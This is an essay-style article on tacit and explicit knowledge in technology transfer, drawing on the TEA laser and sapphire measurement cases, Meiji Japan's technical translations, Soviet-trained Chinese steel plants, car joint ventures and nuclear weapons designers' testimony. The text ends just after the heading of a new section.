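# Tacit and explicit knowledge in technology transfer, and why they matter for AI competition between nations

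## What is tacit knowledge, and why are written instructions often not enough?

Technology transfer is the movement of a working technical ability from one firm or country to another, by sale, training, migration, copying or theft. It involves both explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people have recorded in words, numbers, drawings or code, so that others can copy it without the author's help. Tacit knowledge is what people use in their work but have not written down, or cannot, and it passes mainly through practice and personal contact. Engineers usually speak of know-how, the practical ability to make a technology work, which nearly always combines the two. The distinction began in philosophy and was later taken up by sociologists of science and economists. It now matters to governments too, because a country that wants to keep a lead in chipmaking or artificial intelligence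 has to judge how much a rival gains from a stolen file and how much from a departing engineer.

The best-known description of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a million others, usually without being able to say how. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) had already made this point about physical skills. A cyclist may have an entirely wrong theory of how to keep upright and still know how to ride. Polanyi explained that we attend to the performance as a whole while relying on the small muscular acts that make it up. We cannot rely on one of these acts and attend to it at the same moment, so a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Skilled people are therefore poorly placed to write instructions, because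 the details a beginner needs are often the ones they have stopped attending to.

Teaching can convey only part of a skill. An instructor can split it into its component movements, but the pupil still has to find the knack of putting them together. A pupil who finds it has, in Polanyi's words, "discovered for himself something we have not been able to tell him". Judgement, too, can be only partly taught. Medical students can do little with textbook lists of symptoms until they have practised at the bedside. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognised the man only from a film of him walking about.

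*Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) recounts that Polanyi had done industrial research and co-owned several patents. In his book *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he extended the argument to factories. He wrote that even in cloth and steel making, efficiency and quality depended on some "unspecifiable know-how". He also concluded more generally that no text is self-explanatory, because a statement convinces only someone who understands it, and "all understanding is tacit". On this view, a blueprint is always an incomplete set of instructions that the reader has to fill in.

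### How each kind of knowledge travels

Firms also know things that no individual employee knows. *The Battle over Knowledge* (Alfaro, Chen and Javorcik, 2026), a review of economic research on multinational companies, divides what such companies know into codified (explicit), tacit and organisational knowledge. Codified knowledge, such as a circuit diagram, a patent or a dataset, is the easiest to transfer, and a competent recipient can reproduce whatever it describes. The review also counts equipment as codified knowledge. This stretches the term a little, because nobody can read a machine tool, but a buyer can run one without knowing how to design it.

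Tacit knowledge is held by people, such as a steelworker who can tell by looking that a melt is ready. It spreads when such workers change jobs or spend long enough beside others. Organisational knowledge is held in a firm's routines, its division of labour and its relations with suppliers. For example, when a car maker traces a defective part back through several tiers of subcontractors, dozens of people each do part of the work, so an outsider cannot acquire the routine by hiring one of them. The outsider generally has to buy the firm or go into partnership with it.

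The studies that Alfaro and colleagues review find that all these channels operate. Foreign takeovers of Indonesian factories raised total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined, by 13.5 percent after three years, while the factories invested more in machinery and relied more on imported inputs. Domestic firms that employed people with experience in a multinational became more productive. American multinationals have been especially good at transferring their management routines to foreign subsidiaries. None of these findings isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. A takeover brings in machines, people and routines together, and the productivity gain reflects all three. Measuring what documents can do alone requires a case in which everyone had the documents but only some also had experienced people.

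### Seven laboratories and a laser

The sociologist Harry Collins studied such a case in *The TEA Set* (1974). The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser is a carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary air pressure, where an electric discharge through the gas tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory avoided this by firing very short pulses across the gas instead of along it. The laboratory kept the device classified for two years and announced it early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

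In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later those of the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Success was easy to recognise because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

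Nobody Collins spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in touch with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a transfer of staff. Four of the twelve transfers of information that Collins mapped involved somebody moving for a longer period. Twice, his respondents had tried to learn from an intermediary who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both attempts failed.

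Some of the omissions in the articles were deliberate. The early papers served mainly to claim priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists also withheld information from visitors, though more politely. They answered questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors did not learn what they did not know to ask about.

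Other omissions were innocent, as Collins describes in his Physics Today interview. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead from the capacitor to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) was too high for the laser to fire. Builders who had visited a laboratory with a working laser made a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, though some of them had no idea why this mattered.

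The laboratories that gave advice did not fully understand their own machines either. One builder had four conflicting theories of how they worked. The source laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes of one model, which gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. The written specification did harm in this case, and Collins estimates that a conversation between the British laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

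*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins's later work, makes a fair objection to the example of the lead. If nobody knew that the lead's length mattered, it is hard to see what knowledge anyone passed on. The scientists copied an object that happened to be right. The objection is as useful as the original claim to anyone trying to copy a technology, because it means that a working specimen can carry information that no person has. But a specimen is not always enough. One British group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to work or explain why, and gave up.

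Seven laboratories is a small sample, and Collins himself thought the case unusually favourable to his argument because the field was new and the work experimental. He also allowed that laboratories could reinvent the laser independently, since one in Britain and one in France had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. In 2021 he said that nobody succeeded without having spent time in a laboratory with a working laser. This is somewhat stronger than his 1974 account, in which he also counted contact by telephone.

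### A measurement repeated after twenty years

A slower case comes from gravitational-wave physics. Detector builders wanted mirrors made of a material that rings for a long time when struck, because such a material adds less noise. Physicists express this property as the quality factor, or Q. A team under Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. According to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), about twenty years passed before a Western laboratory successfully repeated the measurements. Several Western laboratories had tried for some years and fallen well short.

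To make the measurement, the experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field, and uses a laser to track how fast the vibration dies away. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the crystal look worse than it is. Nearly every mistake therefore lowers the reading, and a laboratory that gets a low reading cannot easily tell whether the crystal or its own technique is at fault.

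In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group then worked alone with a piece of Russian sapphire, trying twenty different suspensions over three weeks without success. When they wrote to Checkhov, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. They carried on anyway, because a week of working with him had persuaded them that he was careful and honest. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and they worked ninety hours from one Sunday to the next and measured a Q of over 100 million, the first in the West. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

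Much of what the Glasgow physicists had learned was mundane. Checkhov pumped out the chamber for half as long as they did, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for trial runs and the time saved let him do more of them. He hung the crystal on very short threads and used fine Chinese silk, where Glasgow had used steel piano wire. He would vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he believed a low result, and the leader of the Glasgow group said that patience was the main thing they learned. He also greased the thread, sometimes by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The crystal wobbled if there was too much grease, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little, and the Glasgow physicists came to judge the amount by eye. The grease also varied from person to person, so "Fred-grease" and "George-grease" began to be recorded separately in the laboratory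 notebook.

Nature's 2014 editorial *A little knowledge* simplifies this into a story about grease. The Moscow group's book, available in English from 1985, had already called for a fatty film where the thread touches the crystal and suggested pork fat. It also included a diagram of a crystal on a very short suspension, although a reader could easily take it for a schematic drawing. The facts had been in print for well over a decade, but readers could not tell from the text how much these details mattered compared with the others, or how much trouble to take over them.

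Tacit knowledge accounts for only part of the delay, as Collins says. The Cold War had kept Russian and Western physicists apart. The Western physicists suspected that the Russians had special crystals from military work, and the Russians did not correct them. An Australian group also said in July 1999 that it had replicated the result independently, using a tungsten wire, so a visit to Moscow was helpful but not strictly necessary.

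### What people could write down, and what they could not

"Cannot tell" may mean "cannot at the moment" or "cannot ever", and many definitions do not specify which. For example, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007), call knowledge tacit when it "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, addresses this ambiguity by sorting tacit knowledge by what prevents people from telling it.

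In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is unsaid "for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge sits in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, like the rules of a language, which speakers absorb by living among other speakers. Collins argues that people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but that nobody can at present foresee how to do this for the collective kind, though he does not rule out that someone will one day.

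Writing a thing down and making it usable are separate achievements, as the bicycle shows. Polanyi himself supplied the formula. To correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider must steer into a curve on the side of the lean whose radius r satisfies

r ∝ v² / α

so that a faster rider needs a gentler curve and a bigger lean calls for a tighter one. The formula is explicit knowledge about balance, and no human being can ride by calculating it. A robot with quick enough reactions might. Collective knowledge resists even this treatment. Collins's case is the master baker: machines can take over a great deal of the work, but the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable draws on what a community of bread eaters will accept, and that can shift.

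Collins now thinks that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge. Someone could have told them about the lead if anyone had realised they needed telling. He reads the sapphire case in a similar way, because he found no sign that the deepest layer of knowledge had to pass between Moscow and Glasgow, whose physicists already shared the same broad scientific language. This weakens the case for seeing tacit knowledge as a permanent barrier, since most of the missing pieces in both cases could be written down once somebody had noticed them. A learner, however, cannot tell the kinds of tacit knowledge apart, because they come mixed together and feel the same. As long as they remain unspoken, the way to get any of them is to spend time with someone who has them.

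### Writing as a cost

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, the economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue that much of what people call tacit knowledge is merely uncodified. Nobody has written it down because doing so was not worth the effort. Good documentation takes up skilled people's time and mostly benefits others. On this account, the line between tacit and explicit knowledge depends on incentives at least as much as on the nature of the knowledge, and it can shift as incentives change.

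The history of the TEA laser supports them to some extent. By 1974 a scientific journal had published an article with scale drawings, electrical layouts, instructions for making a special machining tool, and the manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory that set out to build the laser from this article began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. Two Canadian firms had found it worthwhile to package the skill as a product and were manufacturing the laser. One British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build its own.

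The economists' argument is weaker for new techniques. Collins points out that a new and difficult experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, and that the person who can do it and the person who cannot may focus on different ones. Someone writing instructions cannot list them all and does not yet know which to choose. The Canadians could not have written a page on lead inductance in 1970, even if someone had paid them to. As a simple remedy, Collins suggests that experimenters report how many months and failed runs a result took, so that readers know how long to persevere. Cowan and his co-authors have a stronger case for mature techniques, where practitioners have found out what matters and the cost of writing is probably the main obstacle.

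This account gives a company less reason than Polanyi's does to think its secrets are safe. A firm that opens a second plant, or that loses experienced staff every year, has good reason to write down its practice, which creates documents that someone can steal. A rival can also get the missing knowledge by hiring people or by running its own trials until something works. Relational tacit knowledge therefore adds expense and delay, which a rich or patient rival can bear.

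A thief is still worse off than an invited visitor. The laser builders often failed after a first visit and then telephoned or went back, but a thief with stolen papers has nobody to ask. The thief also has to decide how long to keep trying after the first failures, without someone like Checkhov to show that the method deserves the effort. Someone copying a product already on sale at least knows that it can be made to work, which matters more than it might seem. Helium–neon lasers take great patience to align, and a physicist told Collins that "if you didn't know that this laser could lase, you would never believe it".

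### What the recipient already knows

Successful transfer also depends on the recipient. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called a recipient's ability to understand and use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity, which depends on what the recipient already knows. The number of visits a British laboratory needed before its laser worked depended partly on the expertise it started with. At the Canadian laboratory, one physicist saw that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of the transformer, a component that specialists then thought insignificant. He said that only previous experience had let him see this.

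Reverse engineering, or working out how a product is made by taking it apart, also depends on what the investigator already knows. Beira quotes Polanyi's claim that a physical and chemical investigation of a machine "can say nothing at all about the way the machine works". That is true of an investigator who knows only physics and chemistry, but an engineer who has built similar machines can infer from the same parts what each is for.

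A statistical study by Gong (2023), cited by Alfaro and colleagues, found that innovation by the Chinese subsidiaries of American multinationals raised the productivity of nearby Chinese firms. The effect was larger where absorptive capacity was higher and where the local firm's technology was closer to the investor's. In Collins's terms, a community of trained specialists already has the collective knowledge of its field, which nobody knows how to write down. The knowledge it still lacks is mostly relational, and a leaked document or a few well-chosen recruits may supply it. The same document would be of little use to a country without such a community.

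Transferring technology costs money even when the recipient is capable and the owner wants to help. Economists have studied this cost at least since the 1970s, when David Teece examined it in multinational firms. More recently, Wolfgang Keller and Stephen Yeaple, in work that Alfaro and colleagues review, estimated that the cost of moving knowledge within a multinational accounts for much of the tendency of subsidiaries to sell less the further they are from headquarters. It also helps explain why multinationals keep their most knowledge-intensive work at headquarters. These costs arise even within a single company, where the sender has every reason to be frank and can fly in an engineer when the instructions fail.

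The gains from a successful handover can also be lost later. Beata Javorcik and Steven Poelhekke found that when foreign owners sold factories they had earlier bought, the productivity gains from the original takeover reversed. Part of the loss may come from customers or suppliers that left with the owner. But a factory usually keeps its machines and manuals when it is sold, and Alfaro and colleagues take the result as evidence that the gains had depended on headquarters staying involved.

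## How did latecomer countries acquire the know-how of industrial leaders?

Every country that industrialised after Britain relied partly on techniques that others had worked out first. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962) argued that a country may develop differently because it is behind. Marx had written that the advanced country shows the backward one its own future, which Gerschenkron called a half-truth. A latecomer can borrow what the leaders had to invent, so it may grow faster than they did once it starts to industrialise, and the further behind it starts, the more there is to borrow. Economists call this the advantage of backwardness. Gerschenkron also expected latecomers to depend more on banks or the state to raise capital and direct its use.

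However, borrowing technology is cheap only if the knowledge can be transferred. If Polanyi was right about "unspecifiable know-how", a latecomer that buys machines and manuals should get disappointing results until it also finds people who have done the work. Four episodes give some idea of how far that is true, each involving the transfer of a different mixture of machines, documents, people and management across a border.

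### Britain's bans and two men who ignored them

Britain tried to keep its lead by law. An act of 1718 made it an offence to recruit artisans for work abroad, and from 1774 Parliament also banned the export of textile machinery. It lifted the restrictions on artisans in 1824 and the last of those on machinery in 1843. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, quote the historian Doron Ben-Atar on the American spies who toured the British Isles looking for both new machines and skilled workers to run and maintain them.

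Samuel Slater served his apprenticeship in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, a partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered frame had mechanised cotton spinning. He sailed for America in 1789 with no drawings. Almy and Brown, a merchant firm in Rhode Island, already owned spinning machines that Americans had built on Arkwright's pattern, but could not get them to run properly. Slater rebuilt the machinery from memory with the help of local craftsmen, and the mill was spinning by the end of 1790. Arkwright had patented the frame in 1769, so America was some twenty years behind, but with Slater's experience the firm went from faulty machines to a working mill in about a year.

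William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, tried to establish himself in Russia and Sweden before settling in 1799 in Verviers, a wool town in what is now Belgium. He built carding and spinning machines for the local cloth manufacturers and later moved the business to Liège. In 1817 his son John opened works at nearby Seraing that made iron and steam engines. Belgium thus acquired a machine-building industry, which did more for it than any smuggled machine, a quarter of a century before Britain lifted its ban on exporting machines.

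Slater and Cockerill are famous because they succeeded, so we cannot infer from their careers how many others the law stopped or how much it delayed the techniques' arrival. Their careers do show that the ban was hard to enforce on people, because customs officers could open a crate to look for machinery but could not easily tell a mechanic from any other passenger.

### Meiji Japan hires teachers

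Japan faced a harder problem than America or Belgium because almost nobody there could read English. The United States forced the country to open to foreigners in 1854, after centuries of isolation. In 1868 a group of nobles overthrew the shogunate, the military government that had ruled since the 1600s, and took power in the name of the Emperor Meiji. They made the search for foreign knowledge official policy.

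A purchasing agent for Japan's old regime had advised that anyone who bought a "dead machine" abroad should also bring home a "live machine", meaning an instructor. The Japanese government hired 2,400 foreigners, who supplied about 9,500 person-years of training. More than half of this training went to schools and colleges or to the ministries that were building transport, telegraph and other networks. In 1879 the foreigners cost the equivalent of two-thirds of the public works budget. Japanese also went abroad to learn, including about a hundred officials and students who left on a two-year mission in 1871. That year the government also founded the Imperial College of Engineering under a young Scottish engineer, Henry Dyer. Its students read British manuals in English and spent long periods working in mines and companies.

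This resembles Slater's story on a larger scale. But the Japanese government also paid for translations, and Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that these translations enabled Japan to industrialize. Their study is the strongest evidence that codified knowledge can drive catch-up.

Manufactures made up about a quarter of Japan's exports in 1868 and still did in 1883, twenty-five years after the country opened to trade. The share then climbed steeply until 1896 and stayed at around 60 percent until the Second World War. No other region in the study's data saw a comparable change.

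To find out what people could have read, the economists searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 percent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic could choose from 71. Japanese readers were not much better off, since translators had produced Japanese versions of only eight Western technical books between 1500 and 1860.

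One difficulty was that Japanese had no words for the things the books described. Japan's first cotton-spinning mill, at Kagoshima, began with an English book that interested the local lord. Nobody could translate it directly into Japanese, so a translator spent a year turning it into Dutch, which the lord's technical adviser could read. The mill began operating in 1867, eleven years after the adviser's appointment.

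Government translators in Japan coined technical terms from Chinese characters that every literate Japanese already knew. The telegraph, for example, became *denshin*, or "electric message". They put the terms in dictionaries so that all translators would use the same word for the same thing. The language had been gaining about 100 new words a year, and after a large dictionary appeared in 1871 it gained more than 1,000. At least 74 percent of those who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 were government employees, probably because a private publisher that paid for a translation could not stop competitors from paraphrasing it. The national library's stock of technical books in Japanese grew from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890, more than any European language except English and French had in 1870.

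### Did the books cause the growth?

A surge in books followed by a surge in exports proves little by itself, because so much else in Japan was changing. Juhász and her co-authors therefore asked whether the industries that grew fastest were the ones with most to learn from the new books. They collected 460 English-language technical manuals, mostly from the middle of the nineteenth century, and compared their wording with summaries of the British patents issued between 1780 and 1852. They turned each body of text into a vector, a list of weighted word counts in which words that appear in every document count for less. For each industry i they then calculated

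BPR_i = (P · M_i) / (‖P‖ ‖M_i‖)

where P is the vector for the patents and M_i the vector for that industry's manuals. This score, which they call British Patent Relevance, is 0 if the two texts share no vocabulary and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn came top with 0.146 and lead came bottom with 0.007. Nothing written in Japanese enters the calculation. This matters, because officials may have chosen to translate books for industries that already looked promising.

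Across 71 Japanese industries, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with export growth that was 12 percentage points a year faster between the early 1880s and the late 1900s. The difference is probably this large partly because many of these industries had exported little at the start. Productivity growth was an estimated 1.2 percentage points a year faster, which compounds to about a third over twenty-five years. The economists had no factory records, so they inferred productivity from trade flows.

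The comparison with other countries supports their account. Their trade data cover 37 regions and 93 industries. Outside Japan, the relationship was reversed on average, and exports grew 3 percentage points a year more slowly for each standard deviation. Regions that spoke English, French, German or Italian did better on this measure than the rest.

The timing is even more persuasive. Between 1875 and 1880, Japan's exports grew more slowly in the high-scoring industries, as they did in other poor countries. The relationship turned positive around 1890 and was statistically significant by 1895. By then Japan had been open to trade for 37 years, and the government had carried out most of its major institutional reforms by 1875, so neither explains the reversal very well. The Japanese results also hold when Juhász and colleagues leave out textiles, exclude Asian customers, control for each industry's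 use of steam power, or use American patents instead of British ones.

Whether the same thing happened elsewhere is less clear. Regions that spoke the four European languages had an advantage of 7.8 points over other regions outside Japan, but those other regions had a coefficient of minus 7.0. Adding the two gives the European-language regions a net effect of less than one point, compared with 12 for Japan. The economists' explanation is that Japan had more to learn from the old British patents because it started late. This is plausible, but the evidence for a large effect then comes mainly from one country.

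The study also cannot fully separate the effect of the books from that of the teachers. The government hired most heavily in the early 1870s, but this could still have contributed to a change around 1890, because students who entered the engineering college in those years would have been running works by the 1880s. Serguey Braguinsky, whose research Juhász and colleagues cite, found that cotton mills with at least one college-educated engineer had higher productivity and better returns in the 1890s. Those engineers had both read the manuals and received practical training.

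The techniques were also old. By 1880 the patents in the sample were between 28 and 100 years old, and British practitioners had long since learned which details mattered. Cowan, David and Foray would expect written instructions to convey know-how best under these conditions. Readers also often had the machine in front of them. Several large Japanese mills ran training schools for their workers, using textbooks that were mainly translated catalogues and instructions from Platt Brothers, a British machine maker. A spinner probably learned much more from such books than someone who had never seen a spinning frame would have.

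The translations still mattered, because they made a few thousand instructors enough for a whole country. Without them, each factory would have needed its own foreigner or a manager who read English. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that by 1910, some forty years after the Kagoshima mill opened, Japan's textile mills produced 96 percent as much per unit of capital as Britain's, and its weaving mills 98 percent. The figures for China were 79 and 66 percent.

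China later tried the same policy, translating from Russian instead of English. The number of technical books in Chinese rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, but income per head had barely increased by 1961, and sustained growth began only after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame Mao's policies and conclude that codification is necessary but not sufficient for development.

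### Soviet machines with and without Soviet teachers

In the 1950s China imported both machines and teachers from the Soviet Union, and a diplomatic quarrel between the two countries makes it possible to separate the effect of the machines from that of the teaching. The Soviet Union agreed to help build the "156 Projects" (139 in the end), a set of industrial complexes worth 45.7 percent of China's 1949 GDP. Each plant was to duplicate a Soviet one, receiving Soviet machinery and blueprints and then experts who would stay for about three years. The experts taught mathematics, physics and chemistry to engineers, quality control and planning to supervisors, and machine operation to technicians.

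Almost all the Soviet machinery and training meant for Chinese steel plants arrived late. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment, the Soviet experts had to learn to use the newest furnaces themselves, and their interpreters were slow to master Chinese. In July 1960 the Soviet government withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) followed the 304 steel plants in the programme from 1949 to 2000. By the time of the withdrawal, 98 plants had received both machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither and kept using old Chinese equipment. The three groups had been alike in output, productivity and workforce beforehand. Accidents on the Soviet side seem to have determined what each plant received, which makes the comparison unusually close to an experiment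 for industrial history.

Three of the plants, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were meant to copy the same works in Volgograd. Baotou got both its blast furnace and its instructors, but Tangshan got only the furnace because the instructors had to go home before reaching the plant. A fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan. Gardner Clark, an expert on both countries' steel industries, toured the plants in the early 1960s and found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan he saw workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of what they made.

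The full sample supports his claim. For the first two years, plants that received only machinery produced no more than plants that received nothing. They produced 12 percent more after seven years, but the lead then shrank and was no longer detectable after twenty. Plants that also received training produced 7.9 percent more than the machinery-only plants after two years, 19.1 percent more within twenty and 48.7 percent more after forty. They did this with similar numbers of workers and amounts of coke and iron.

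Some of what the experts taught was simple. A routine for taking samples cut the time needed to test the hot metal's chemistry from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch while they were still making it. The trained plants also did more preventive maintenance and lost fewer hours to breakdowns. Any manager could have understood these practices from a page of instructions. The plants that received only machinery had the blueprints, but these presumably described the furnace without explaining how skilled workers ran it.

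The gap kept widening after the teachers had left, and such habits do not explain why. By the late 1960s the Soviet equipment was obsolete and a Western embargo kept China from buying replacements, so the trained plants made their own. They were also more likely to adopt two newer technologies than plants that had received nothing, while the machinery-only plants were no more likely to do so. These were the basic oxygen process, in which steelmakers blow oxygen through molten iron, and continuous casting, which replaced the pouring of steel into separate moulds. The Soviet experts had encouraged factories to set up research laboratories, and the trained plants also opened schools for technicians so they could train their next generation of skilled staff. Once China opened to trade after 1978, the trained plants exported 33.9 percent more steel to the West than the machinery-only plants did.

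By contrast, when foreign owners sold their factories, the productivity gains reversed. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Soviet experts were training people to work without them. After visiting the steelworks at Anshan, India's prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru said that Chinese staff ran the whole process there, whereas the British and Americans in India never let Indians manage the most important parts.

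The study has limits as evidence about tacit knowledge. No plant received training without machinery, so the estimates show only what training added to good equipment. Much of the teaching was ordinary classroom science, which is explicit knowledge delivered in person. The figures come from internal reports in a command economy, where managers had reasons to exaggerate, though Giorcelli and Li point out that industry peers checked the figures and that records of new technology from other archives agree with them. A plant's gains also did not necessarily benefit its region. Stephan Heblich and colleagues, whom Giorcelli and Li cite, found that by 2010 counties with a project had lost their earlier lead over similar counties without one, because they had specialised too narrowly.

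### Cars for market access

By the time China wanted to make modern cars, it had a large market to bargain with. Foreign car makers that wanted access to this market had to form joint ventures with Chinese firms, an arrangement economists call quid pro quo. The Chinese partners also sold their own models, and the government hoped they would use what they learned in the ventures to improve them.

Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, used detailed scores for different aspects of each car model's quality to test whether Chinese firms learn from their partners. If they do, their own cars should become good at the same things. A firm whose partner makes excellent engines but mediocre seats, for example, should gain more on engines than on seats. Comparing aspects of the same car removes the effect of the firm's general competence.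 The economists found that Chinese firms did gain more where their partners were strong, and traced this to workers who changed employers and to shared supplier networks.

Ownership ties to a foreign partner had a modest effect, accounting for 8.3 percent of the quality improvement in the affiliated firms' own models between 2001 and 2014, relative to the models of Chinese firms without such ties. An earlier version of the study, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, estimated gains of 3.8 to 12.7 percent in quality and 1.0 to 3.5 percent in profits between 2007 and 2014. It also ruled out several other explanations, including patent transfers and partners selling to similar customers.

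The 8.3 percent covers only the extra benefit of being a partner, not everything China's car industry learned from foreigners. An engineer trained in a joint venture could take a job with any Chinese firm, and a parts maker that had learned to meet a foreign company's standards could sell to all of them. Knowledge that spread this way also raised the quality of the comparison group, so it does not show up in the estimate. The rule did little for the chosen partners in particular, but its effect on the industry as a whole may have been much larger.

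### What the learners brought

All four cases involved people who had already done the work, whether they emigrated, came on contract or moved to a firm across town. So did chipmaking later in Taiwan and South Korea. Machines nearly always came too, but the Rhode Island merchants and the managers at Tangshan got poor results from machines alone. Documents played a leading role only in Japan, where the government had also educated a public that could use them. By 1890, 90.6 percent of Japanese boys and 71.7 percent of girls were enrolled in elementary school, and the curriculum reserved at least 40 percent of class time for scientific subjects. In Chinese factories in 1957, fewer than 35 percent of engineering and technical staff had any education beyond technical middle school, which may be why three years of instruction made so much difference there.

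Japan could afford schooling on this scale because of a land tax introduced in 1873. By 1884 it was raising eight times as much tax per head as China. Education took 11 percent of the Japanese budget in 1880, and Juhász and colleagues estimate that a Chinese government that matched Japan's spending per head would have had almost nothing left for anything else. This fits Gerschenkron's view that latecomers need a strong state, though it also means that the countries with the most know-how to acquire are often the least able to pay for it.

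Earlier industry also helped. Slater relied on local craftsmen who could make his parts, and Cockerill found customers in Verviers who already knew the wool trade. But earlier industry was not essential. Most of the Chinese steel plants were on new sites, and Giorcelli and Li get similar results when they leave out Manchuria, where Japan had built factories before the war. Those plants, however, had teachers on site for three years, which few learners can expect.

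The transfer of know-how depended more on the teachers' willingness to teach than on their governments' willingness to let them. Slater and Cockerill broke British law for profit, and Japan paid a high price for its instructors' time. But the foreign car makers had good reason to teach their partners no more than they had to. The Soviet experts were the most generous teachers while the alliance lasted. When their government recalled them, 98 of the 304 steel plants had already received training, but the other 206 were left without it.

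## How far did stolen designs carry weapons programmes?

The experts whom the Soviet government recalled from China in 1960 included two nuclear weapons designers. They had taught very little. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, their Chinese colleagues remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak", though they left behind some shredded papers that were still legible and useful. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964. Weapons are a harder test of tacit knowledge than steel or cars, because those who have the knowledge refuse to teach it and the governments that want it will spend almost anything.

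### What the bomb designers said

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case that nuclear weapons depend on skills nobody has written down. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, had expected the design work to be easy. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that the theoretical problems might need three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some had come to purify plutonium, but many were there because turning the physics into a working bomb raised engineering problems that nobody had foreseen.

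This proves that the physics was not enough, but not that the rest was tacit. As MacKenzie and Spinardi admit, the physicists may have lacked explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had. Their interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories are more direct evidence. They asked how designers worked, without asking about any particular weapon.

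American weapons designers had computer programs of up to a million lines that simulated an explosion, but they did not fully trust them. One designer said that the programs accounted for 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only half. A prediction of a test's explosive power was "pretty good" if the result came within 25 percent of it. Designers also relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a simulation to believe and which small changes in a weapon mattered. One had tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic". A newcomer who knew the right physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty.

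Some of this knowledge was organisational. Younger designers took their results to colleagues who had seen many tests, and no design went into production without long review. The written specifications were never complete, so factory workers learned how to fill the gaps.

The designers had a motive for stressing the role of judgement. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and they could argue against it more strongly if only testing could maintain their skill. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the computer specialists, who might be expected to defend their programs. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the designers had spent their careers refining sophisticated weapons. Cruder weapons tolerate more error, so the designers' testimony reveals less about what a beginner needs.

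### Two attempts to copy one bomb

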